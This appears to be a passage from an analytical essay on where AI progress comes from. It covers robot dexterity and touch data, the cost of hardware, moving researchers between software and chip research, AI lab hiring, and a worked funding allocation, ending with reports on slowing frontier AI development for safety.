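Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, doubts that more data of the present kind will be enough. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that investors were paying for the wrong kind of training. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025). Videos don't record what those receptors detect, so on this view a robot couldn't learn to hold an egg just by watching people, however long it watched. Data from people steering robots has a similar gap, because most of them can't feel what the robot touches.

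Experiments on people support Brooks. People with numbed fingertips grip much harder than they need to and drop things more often, even though their hands and brains otherwise work as well as before. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, tested whether the same is true of people steering a robot. They gave a simple robot a fingertip that measures where it is pressed, and the operator a pad with 32 tiny bumps that reproduced the pattern on their own finger. Ten people used the robot to roll a peg they couldn't see. With the pad, they finished 33 percent faster and moved more like people using a bare finger.

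Kota and colleagues then trained one model on recordings made with the pad and another on recordings made without it. The first needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the second needed 19. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in the pad's favour about 6 percent of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. But the first model was also clearly faster, by 29 percent. Both models could use the robot's touch sensor, but the first did better because its human teachers had been able to feel what they were doing. A company might therefore benefit from improving the steering equipment as well as the robot.

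The best reply to Brooks is that people used Li and colleagues' controller to turn screwdrivers and change bulbs, even though it had no touch sensor. But it had the motion-capture system, which a home doesn't have. When the robot worked alone, it had only ordinary cameras, and it failed to grasp the brush's thin handle in 8 of 15 trials. Li and colleagues blame the difficulty of placing the fingers precisely using images alone, a problem that touch might solve. So touch doesn't seem necessary for all skilled work, but it would probably help where a robot can't see well enough.

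Robot makers are adding touch sensing anyway. Figure's latest humanoid has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, for jobs such as picking out a single pill.

Brooks also predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved, according to Scientific American. In July 2026, Aitu estimated that its fabric-handling robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. If customers confirm that, Brooks's forecast was too late by most of a decade for narrow factory jobs. It may hold up better for homes, since Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind calls true dexterity a distant goal in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

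### Batteries, wear and cost

Batteries limit a robot less than one might expect. Figure says its latest humanoid has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about five hours and charges at 2 kilowatts through the robot's feet. A full recharge therefore takes about 70 minutes, and the robot can work about four-fifths of the time, so five robots could keep four workstations running around the clock. A home robot can charge when it is idle.

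Wear is harder to judge because few humanoids have worked for long. The BMW trial lasted ten months but totaled only 1,250 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Sacra reports that Figure used what it learned there to redesign the electronics in the forearm and wrist. A better AI model could not have fixed those parts, so a company should start durability tests early.

Brooks expects little from falling prices. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that lift what people lift might one day cost a quarter as much, because today's are about four times as large as they need to be. The Chinese company Unitree's first humanoid cost about $90,000 in 2023, and its R1 cost $5,900 two years later, a larger drop than the one Brooks described. But the R1 is much smaller and its basic version has no working fingers, so it can't do the work he was talking about.

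The limits of a home robot's software can cost its owner more than the body does. 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 and lets owners schedule remote help from a person when a task is too hard for the robot. Suppose the robot lasts five years and needs an hour of help a day, at $20 an hour. The body then costs $4,000 a year and the help costs $7,300. Cutting the body's price to a quarter would save $3,000 a year, while software that halved the need for help would save $3,650. The hours of help and the hourly rate are invented, but a buyer can replace them with real figures after a few weeks of use.

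### Whether skills carry over to a new body

If a model can use recordings from one robot to control another, data keeps its value when a company changes its hardware. Robots also keep their value longer, because their owners can install models that learned from newer robots. If skills don't carry over, a company has to collect data again for every new body.

In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model with parts of the training data left out. The wheeled robots in the test had only about 400 hours of their own recordings. The company reports that they succeeded in 83 percent of trials with all the data, 67 percent without its older recordings from other kinds of robot, and 57 percent without recordings from fixed robots in many different homes. Most of the useful training data for a home robot can therefore come from robots that can't move around a home.

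Mixing such data requires care, because different robots and operators do the same task in different ways, and some do it badly. Physical Intelligence found that simply combining all the data gave poor results. For its π0.7 model, it added descriptions to the recordings, including how well the robot did the task, so that the model could learn from failures without imitating them.

Recordings of human hand movements can also be reused for different robot hands. Li and colleagues used the same recordings to train controllers for the SharpaWave and for the LeapHand, which has four fingers and 16 joints, and only had to recalculate how each hand should copy the movements. People steering the LeapHand turned a cylinder successfully in 60 percent of trials and a block in 73 percent, compared with 80 percent for both objects with the SharpaWave.

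A new robot body usually still needs some practice data of its own. Parada reports that the smallest Gemini Robotics 2 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Even two arms of the same model can differ enough to matter. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), researchers moved a pipe-fitting skill to a second arm with 50 extra demonstrations. Recording them took about 15 minutes, much less work than collecting all the data again.

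Some researchers go further and conclude from results like these that general models will make cheap robot bodies useful. Physical Intelligence expects such models to bring "a Cambrian explosion of robotics applications". A good model can use vision to correct a cheap arm when it misses its target, so the arm no longer has to be precise.

There is some early evidence for this. A customer of Physical Intelligence reports that its robots became more reliable and got more done with each new generation of models. Google DeepMind has also adapted its smallest model to the SO101, a small arm that hobbyists can build for a few hundred dollars. However, Google DeepMind (2026) tested that model mainly on two-armed robots that stay in one place, so the results don't establish how well it would work on cheap robots that move around.

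A better model can't make a motor stronger or add a missing sensor. The three-way test can help a buyer predict how much a cheap robot will improve, because a skilled person's success rate when steering it is a rough estimate of what a future model could achieve. If people can do the job with the robot 95 percent of the time and today's model succeeds 50 percent of the time, the robot is likely to get much better through software updates. If people succeed only 55 percent of the time even with good controls, the buyer should look for a robot with a better body.

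A robot company can similarly protect its data by keeping the original videos, the positions of the objects and the forces on them, not just the motor commands, which are of little use on a different robot. This also makes it easier to change suppliers, which matters because many robot bodies come from China, and The Next Web reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

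### Devices built around an AI model

Consumer devices are simpler than robots, but their makers also have to judge what hardware a model needs. The Humane AI Pin went on sale in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. It was a small badge with a camera, a microphone and a projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. Its maker, Humane, hoped that people would talk to a language model instead of looking at their phones.

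Reviewers found that Humane's Pin answered slowly and often wrongly, got hot, ran out of power quickly, and was hard to read in daylight. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. The Pins lost their connection to Humane's servers at the end of that month, by which time the first buyers had paid about $940 for ten months of use. After that, the Pins could still report their battery level but could do little else.

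The Pin's models ran on servers, where Humane could replace them with better ones, so outdated models didn't cause its failure. No update could cool the badge or brighten the projector. A version of the three-way test would have shown this before the launch, if Humane had given people the same questions to ask the same model on a phone and on the Pin. Wrong answers on both would have pointed to the model, and problems that occurred only on the Pin would have pointed to the device or the software connecting it to the model. A phone also has a screen, so its owner can check an answer or do the job without AI.

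Meta's Ray-Ban glasses went on sale six months before the Pin, at $299, and from the start they could take pictures, play music and make calls. In April 2024, the month the Pin went on sale, an update let most American owners ask the glasses questions about what they were seeing. By early 2025, Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica had sold two million pairs. The glasses connect to the internet through the owner's phone, so less hardware has to fit into the frame. Even with a useless AI model, they would still have worked as sunglasses with a camera, whereas the Pin needed the models of 2024 to be good enough to replace a phone.

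## Finding out whether moving people changes the pace

A robot company that finds its software at fault may assign more people to the control model, perhaps including some of the engineers who designed the arm. Whether this speeds up progress depends on how much of the new people's work duplicates what others are doing, how long they take to learn the job, and what happens to the work they left.

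### Why twice the people bring less than twice the progress

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and 100 researchers each choose one without knowing what the others have chosen. Some of them pick the same idea, so on average they test only 63 different ones. With 200 researchers they test 87, so doubling the number of researchers increases the number of ideas tested by only 37 percent. A well-organised laboratory can avoid most of this duplication by assigning the ideas, but competing laboratories keep their results secret and will often repeat each other's work.

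Some steps also have to follow one another. If a round of experiments takes three months and each round builds on the best result of the last, a year fits only four rounds, however many people work on them. More people can test more ideas in each round, but the best of 100 ideas is rarely ten times as good as the best of ten. If the gains from ideas follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 100 is about 1.6 times as good.

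Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* allows for these losses with the exponent λ in the Jones equation:

g = S^λ / A^β,

where research effort S and the level of technology A determine the rate of progress g, as before. If λ is below 1, twice the effort makes progress less than twice as fast. The shortfall is the parallelisation penalty, which is the loss from having people work at the same time instead of one after another. The exponent also gives the next researcher's contribution as a share of the average one:

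| λ | Pace with twice the researchers | Pace with ten times the researchers | Next researcher's contribution, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 20% |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, while an estimate based on the chess program Stockfish was about 0.4. If λ were 0.4 for teams of every size, 1,000 researchers would make only 16 times as much progress as one, which is hard to believe. The penalty probably gets worse as a team grows, because people can start with the tasks that are easiest to divide. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes roughly this, with a λ of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With those values, the first fivefold increase in staff makes progress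 3.1 times as fast, and the next fiftyfold increase speeds it up by only another factor of 3.2.

Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that past progress reveals λ only in combination with the other exponents, because the level of a technology has no natural unit. The returns to research are λ/β in this version of the equation, so estimates of them from past growth already include the penalty, and reducing them again would count it twice.

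With any fixed exponent, enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell's model for Epoch AI therefore adds a ceiling:

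effective research = the smaller of S and P,

where P is the amount of research effort that present tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together.

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers, a λ of 0.75 and a ceiling of 3,000 (all invented numbers) would progress 2.3 times as fast if it grew to 3,000 researchers. Growing to 10,000 would bring no further speedup, whereas the equation without a ceiling would give 5.6 times the original pace. At that point, better simulators or better ways of coordinating AI agents would help more than hiring. If they doubled the ceiling, progress would be 3.8 times as fast as at the start.

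Trammell thinks that a shortage of research effort has usually held technology back more than the ceiling has, so the ceiling matters mainly once AI multiplies the number of researchers. To measure the ceiling, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

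### When departments lost scientists or buildings

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. During the Second World War, bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many people and others few, for reasons that had little to do with how their research was going, so economists can treat the losses almost like an experiment.

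Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the value of people and buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientific talent lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing leading scientists did the most damage. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment lowered a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

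This is good evidence that people can be harder to replace than equipment, but a mathematician in 1933 needed little more than a library. Losing its chips would set a modern AI team back much more. Waldinger also measured the effects on departments, not on science as a whole, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad.

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with the fields of other German chemists. American inventors' patents rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the newcomers attracted other researchers to those fields. In this case, moving people changed the pace of invention by more than the newcomers' own work would account for.

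Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), studied what happened when Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States after 1992. They found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers published less, and that some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but total output did not clearly grow.

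A likely reason for the difference is that chemical companies could hire more people when there was more to invent, while mathematics departments had a nearly fixed number of posts. A software laboratory that can't get more compute is like those departments, since each newcomer takes chips from someone else's experiments. A laboratory that can buy more chips is more likely to gain from new people.

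### What it costs to change someone's subject

The émigré chemists changed country but kept working on the same subject, whereas a software researcher who moves into chip design has to change subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what it costs to get scientists to do this, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers looked at how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money on offer and on how far the topic was from their earlier work.

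According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a scientist would have to expect to receive about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent. A $20 million grant programme would therefore pay for about five such changes. The American Council on Science and Health says the scientist would need about 65 percent more than they might have received for continuing their existing research.

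Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more and worked closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants people to stay in chip research should therefore plan to support them for longer than one grant, or help them find permanent jobs there. The NIH's topics also attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this may more than make up for the extra cost.

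Staff whom a company reassigns take time to become good at their new jobs. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. The same was true of scientists who switched to COVID-19 research. A reviewer for The Unjournal praised the data but thought the study had paid too little attention to the benefits of switching and how long they take to arrive (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). Some benefits could be large, because many breakthroughs happen only when researchers take on unfamiliar problems (American Economic Association, *Nudging science in new directions*, 2020).

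Even a temporary loss of skill can greatly reduce the benefit of moving researchers. Suppose two fields have 2,000 researchers each and a λ of 0.7, and 200 people move from software to chips. Progress in software slows by 7.1 percent. Progress in chips speeds up by 6.9 percent if the movers are as productive as their new colleagues, but by only 3.5 percent if they are half as productive. Until they have learned the job, the move makes sense only if speeding up chips by 1 percent is worth at least as much as speeding up software by 2 percent.

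A funder can also try to attract people by raising the budget for a whole field. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that much of the extra money ends up as higher pay, because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of trained scientists grows slowly when pay rises. If a 10 percent larger budget raises pay by 3 percent, it buys only 6.8 percent more research, so using the budget increase to measure the gain overstates it by 47 percent. Goolsbee estimates that studies of government research spending overstate its effect by 30 to 50 percent. Companies that get no government money also have to pay scientists more, so they do less research.

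The effect on pay depends on the type of engineer. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports that defence spending raised the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers in Goolsbee's data, but not that of civil or chemical engineers. Chip designers are often electrical engineers, so if a government spends more on chip research and defence at the same time, the two may compete for the same engineers and push up their pay.

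In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000), the economist Paul Romer criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more. The same criticism applies to chip subsidies today if they pay for research jobs but not for the years of training those jobs require.

### Where able people go

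The choice between software and hardware is part of the larger question of how a society uses its talent. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), argued that able people choose work in which a small advantage in ability brings a large reward. Such work usually has a large market, or contracts that let them keep much of what they earn. The economy grows faster when the best-paid work creates new products, and more slowly when that work mostly redistributes wealth.

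They tested this by comparing growth with what students were studying in 91 countries. When engineering's share of students was ten percentage points higher, growth was about half a percentage point a year faster. When law's share was ten points higher, growth was about 0.3 points a year slower. But countries that are already growing fast need more engineers, so growth may have caused some of the differences in what students studied.

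*Engineering Growth* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, 2022) tries to get around this problem by using the American land-grant colleges, which a government programme set up in the nineteenth century. Counties with more engineers in 1880 are richer today than counties that had fewer engineers but similar literacy and similar numbers of lawyers and doctors. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. The model in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) attributes 20 to 40 percent of the growth in output per person over that period to women and Black Americans moving into work that suited their abilities.

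These studies make it likely that careers matter a great deal in total, but they compare engineering with law, or open professions with closed ones, whereas software and chip research are both productive. Their warning about pay still applies. A software company can copy a good program at almost no cost and sell it worldwide within a day, so it may pay an able person more than a chip company would, even when the chip work is worth as much to everyone else.

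Which researchers move may matter more than how many do. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked a representative sample of American researchers what they would give up for more funding or time, and used the answers to infer how productive the researchers believed they were. By this measure, a few researchers were far more productive than the rest, and the study estimated that dividing the same budget better could be worth billions of dollars. But the measure depends on researchers judging their own productivity correctly, and the study also suggests that funders are not very good at identifying the most productive ones.

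### Hiring at AI companies

AI laboratories have been adding people quickly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts yearly staff growth at 2x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for Google DeepMind. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people in 2023, and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives roughly 5,000 for mid-2026, nearly 60 times as many as at the start of 2023.

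Few of the people Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted vacancies in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of them at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. In the same month, Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted to add about 3,500 people by the end of the year. If research made up the same share of those hires as it did of OpenAI's vacancies, only about 245 of them would be researchers. Total headcount is therefore a poor measure of research effort.

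Anthropic also slowed its hiring in 2024 to keep standards high, after growing from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "talent density beats talent mass," according to Contrary Research.

Meta went furthest in trying to buy talent. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple and others. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and OpenAI told employees it was revising their pay. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and Wang told staff smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

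The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said its new methods reached the level of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year across the field, so Meta's progress was unusually fast. Muse Spark came close to the leading models on many tests, though not in coding, and it did not overtake Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

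The hiring probably did speed Meta up, but its rivals had already worked out much of what it needed to know, and the new staff could bring that knowledge with them. Meta's capital spending also rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, so the researchers arrived along with a lot of new equipment. Each of them also left a gap elsewhere. Meta's results suggest that a company can catch up by hiring from its rivals, but a whole field can't gain in the same way by hiring from itself.

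Universities have long lost AI researchers to companies. Stanford's AI Index reports that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022. A researcher who moves to a company usually gets far more compute, so the move may speed up progress without adding anyone to the field. But teaching suffers later. Gofman and Jin, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), found that students at universities that lost AI professors to industry went on to launch fewer AI startups and raise less money for them.

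### The supply of chip engineers and computing students

In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that American chip companies would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and might fail to fill 67,000 of them. About two-fifths of the gap was in technicians, who mostly keep factories running rather than do research. The association represents companies that benefit when governments pay for training. In the 1980s, America's National Science Foundation made a similar forecast of a shortage of scientists and engineers. The shortage never came, and the foundation's head later apologised.

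Meanwhile, Intel planned to shrink its core workforce from almost 100,000 at the end of 2024 to about 75,000 a year later. One company can lay off thousands of people while another struggles to find engineers who know how to connect memory to an AI chip, so a national total is of little use to someone choosing a job.

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment fell by 18 percent in undergraduate computing programmes and 27 percent in graduate ones. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students are choosing other subjects.

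The fall in computing enrolment will hardly affect research at leading laboratories in the next year or two. Undergraduates who didn't start in 2026 would have graduated around 2030, and most would never have worked on AI models. The graduate figure matters more, because many research jobs go to people with higher degrees. Some of those students could also have become chip designers, and we can't tell from the data whether people who gave up on computing chose electrical engineering instead. If AI does much of the programming by 2030, companies may not need the graduates, but if it doesn't, they will have made a shortage worse by cutting back on entry-level jobs.

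### Checks before moving anyone

No study has randomly moved researchers between AI software and chips, so we don't know whether one more person would speed up progress more in software or in chips. A funder could come closer to an answer by offering grants to software engineers who want to retrain as chip designers, then choosing among the qualified applicants by lottery. After five years, it could compare what the winners and losers had achieved and count how many winners were still designing chips. This would measure the effect on the people who moved, but not how much their leaving set back their old teams.

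Until someone does this, anyone deciding how to divide research effort can learn something from job vacancies. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3 percent of its list in March 2026, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. It also had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven for robotics, so it was advertising almost as many hardware jobs as research jobs, although some of the 43 were software work, such as training robots in simulation. Anthropic had no openings for chip designers. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. How long a job stays open is more informative, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has a daily archive of both companies' advertisements that can be used to check this. If similar jobs stay open for six months, the employer probably has no equally good candidate waiting.

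Pay helps to check claims of a shortage. If chip engineers are scarce, their pay should be rising faster than that of engineers with similar training. The growth in pay matters more than its level, because software has paid well for decades for reasons unrelated to current needs. A funder should also find out how much of any new money would go to raises for people already in the field.

Before moving a team, a laboratory can test how well the team's skills transfer by giving a few members a task that specialists in the new field have already finished and comparing the times. If an experienced software engineer takes three weeks to design a circuit that a chip designer finished in one, the engineer would start at about a third of a specialist's productivity. Repeating the test after three months of training would show roughly how quickly the gap closes. Jobs between the two fields, such as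 writing low-level programs for a new chip, usually require less retraining than a complete change of field.

An individual also has to consider who would do the work otherwise. Suppose the engineer with two job offers would produce 10 units of progress a year at the chip company. The next-best candidate would produce 8 and start six months later. Over four years, the engineer would produce 40 units and the other candidate 28, so the company gains 12 by hiring the engineer. If the other candidate then leaves chip research, the field also gains 12. But if they take a similar chip job that would have stayed empty, the field gains the full 40.

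The engineer can do the same calculation for the software job. At a famous laboratory, the next candidate may be nearly as good, and the number of jobs may depend on how many experiments the laboratory can run. At a small chip company that has been searching for a year, there may be no other candidate.

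## Working an allocation through from start to finish

A funder faces the same questions as the engineer with two job offers, but it can support several fields at once. Suppose a charity can pay 100 researchers for the coming year and wants to divide them among software research, chip technology and robotics. It wants faster progress, which it defines as getting as much AI work as possible per dollar. It does the calculation twice, once counting benefits over three years and once over ten.

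The unit is the percent-year, the benefit of being 1 percent further ahead for one year. A software method that puts the field 2 percent ahead for six months is worth one percent-year, and so is a chip improvement that puts it 0.2 percent ahead for five years.

### From 100 people to a split

The first step is to work out what one year of 1 percent more research effort would bring in each field. It follows from the Jones equation, which Cunningham and colleagues also use. If x is the gain in percent and e is the extra effort in percent, then

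dx/dt = g(e − βx),

with g and β as in the earlier comparison of software and chips. During the grant year e is 1, and afterwards it is 0, so the gain fades, quickly in software and slowly in chips. Adding up each gain from the date people can use the result until the end of the period gives the percent-years in the table.

The funder then adjusts for the size of the field, the compute its researchers won't have, the risk that the result no longer fits the models in use, and the work that would have happened anyway.

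| Step | Software | Chips | Robotics | Assumed figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field | 300,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | all |
| 100 people as a share of the field | 0.033% | 0.05% | 0.2% | |
| Yearly improvement | 3× | 1.3× | 1.5× | robotics |
| Returns to research | 1 | 5 | 2 | robotics |
| Lead time | 6 months | 2 years | 1 year | all |
| Percent-years within three years, from 1% more effort | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.52 | |
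| Percent-years within ten years | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.64 | |
| Part of research effort that people supply | 33% | 60% | 50% | chips, robotics |
| Chance that the result still fits | 90% | 70% | 80% | all |
| Part that would not happen without the funder | 30% | 60% | 50% | all |
| Value of a 1% gain | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | robotics |
| **Score, three years** | 2.65 | 1.62 | 2.09 | |
| **Score, ten years** | 3.00 | 20.5 | 6.57 | |
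| **Researcher-years, three years** | 50 | 19 | 31 | |
| **Researcher-years, ten years** | 2 | 89 | 9 | |

The scores are in thousandths of a percent-year. For software over three years, the funder multiplies 0.88 by 0.033, then by 33, 90 and 30 percent. The 33 percent comes from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. That share lies between the two figures for Anthropic, 26 and 41 percent. A gain in robotics counts for a tenth as much because the funder assumes that robots will do a tenth of the AI work it cares about.

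The funder would pay for the best projects in each field first, so later researcher-years would add less. If they were all equally useful, the funder should put all 100 into the field with the highest score. The table is based on the assumption that a quarter of a field's researchers, working on its best projects, would achieve half as much as all of them. Under that assumption, the best split is in proportion to the squares of the scores.

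Over a three-year horizon, chips do badly because their results arrive with only a year left to count. They overtake software at a horizon of about three years and four months, which is earlier than in the previous comparison because that one added people and equipment together and ignored what others would have paid for. At five years, chips would get 70 of the 100 researcher-years.

Over three years, giving each field a third of the money would lose only 2 percent of the total benefit, so a funder with that horizon should spend its time finding good projects instead of refining the percentages. But over ten years, an equal split would lose 20 percent.

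Better chips also give software researchers more compute for their experiments, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Counting it would hardly change the three-year score for chips but would raise the ten-year score by more than half. Spreading the grant over the whole decade would weaken the case for chips, since the later work would have less time to produce benefits, but chip research would still get about 80 researcher-years.

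### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one figure and leaves the others as they were. The splits are in the order software, chips, robotics, and some don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Assumption | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 / 19 / 31 | 2 / 89 / 9 |
| Compute is the bottleneck in software | 8 / 35 / 57 | 0 / 91 / 9 |
| AI replaces most software researchers | 4 / 36 / 60 | 0 / 91 / 9 |
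| AI does most of the work, but people hold it back | 80 / 8 / 12 | 7 / 84 / 9 |
| Chip design time halves | 36 / 41 / 23 | 2 / 90 / 9 |
| Robots' work is worth twice as much | 26 / 10 / 64 | 1 / 70 / 29 |
| Only 10,000 software researchers count | 100 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 1 |

If compute is the bottleneck, people might supply only 10 percent of the effort in software research instead of 33 percent. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for large experiments would put the figure close to zero. Most of the three-year money then moves to robotics. The robotics column is based almost entirely on assumptions, so a funder in this position should first find out how many people work in robotics research and how fast robotics is improving.

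If AI takes over most software research, the best split between software and hardware could shift either way. If AI simply replaces people, their share of the effort might fall to about 7 percent. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so slow progress on one task limits the gains from the others. As long as some tasks still need people, each person could become more valuable as AI completes the rest. The third changed row assumes that people's share doubles to 67 percent, which gives software 80 of the 100 researcher-years.

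The funder may not have long to find out which is right. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. All of the post's forecasters expect a company will probably be able to do without human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A funder who agrees should pay for software work that people can finish before then. The case for chips would also be weaker. If AI made chip research eight times as fast from the third year on, the ten-year score for chips would fall from 20.5 to 13.8, which is still more than twice the score for robotics.

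Halving the design time shortens the lead time only from 24 months to 19.5, because design took just nine months of Jalapeño's schedule. Over three years, that still puts chips ahead of software, because people can use the result for 16.5 months instead of 12.

Only the count of software researchers changes the ten-year answer. Cutting the returns to chip research by a third would lower the chip share only from 89 to 87 percent, but software would beat chips if fewer than about 44,000 people did the work that matters. A charity usually can't add people to the leading laboratories, so the broad count suits it better. A charity that could place researchers there should put nearly everything into software.

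### A chip designer and a laboratory

An experienced chip designer can start from the same scores but has to adjust them for being less productive in a new field. If the designer would be a third as productive as an experienced software researcher, the software scores fall to 0.88 over three years and 1.00 over ten, compared with 1.62 and 20.5 for chips. The designer should therefore stay in chips at either horizon, even though the funder would put half of its three-year money into software. The funder can hire people who already know the work, and it divides its grant because good projects run out, which is not a concern for one person.

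An offer from a leading laboratory could change this. If only 10,000 software researchers count, the designer's software scores become 26 and 30, both higher than the scores for chips. But those figures assume that 30 percent of the work would not happen without the designer. At a famous laboratory with many good applicants, 5 percent may be more accurate, which would reduce the scores to 4.4 and 5. The laboratory job would then still be better over three years, but the chip job would be better over ten.

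A laboratory choosing between hires and compute has a different problem, because it can buy both. By the earlier estimate of Anthropic's 2025 budget, another $100 million would have bought either 2.4 percent more research compute or 3.4 percent more research staff, counting all non-compute spending as staff. If the company had already divided its budget optimally between the two, either purchase would have raised research effort by the same 1.4 percent.

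To do better, the laboratory needs evidence from outside its budget. The Google DeepMind researcher's guess implied a weight of 0.70 for compute. With that weight, spending $100 million on compute would raise effort by 1.7 percent, while spending it on staff would raise effort by 1.0 percent. The laboratory should lean towards compute, but if it can't get chips soon, it should hire people who can make better use of the chips it has. It can also spend the money on running AI agents as researchers, though Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend this way.

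The laboratory's answer also differs from the charitable funder's because the laboratory benefits from being first. A method that a rival would have found three months later adds little to the world's progress, but the three-month lead may be worth a great deal to the laboratory. The laboratory therefore has no reason to discount software work as heavily as the funder does.

### When the aim is safety or time to prepare

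The calculation so far counts faster progress as a benefit, but someone who wants society to have more time to prepare for dangerous AI would count it as a harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

Anthropic acted on this in November by delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's measures as first steps towards rules for the whole industry. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Smaller experiments continued,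 and Amodei expected them to make up some of the delay, but far from all of it.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities very little. In their model, the median postponement is only two to three days, about a sixteenth of the six weeks, though they believe this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Pre-training is only one source of progress, and the researchers kept working on the others.

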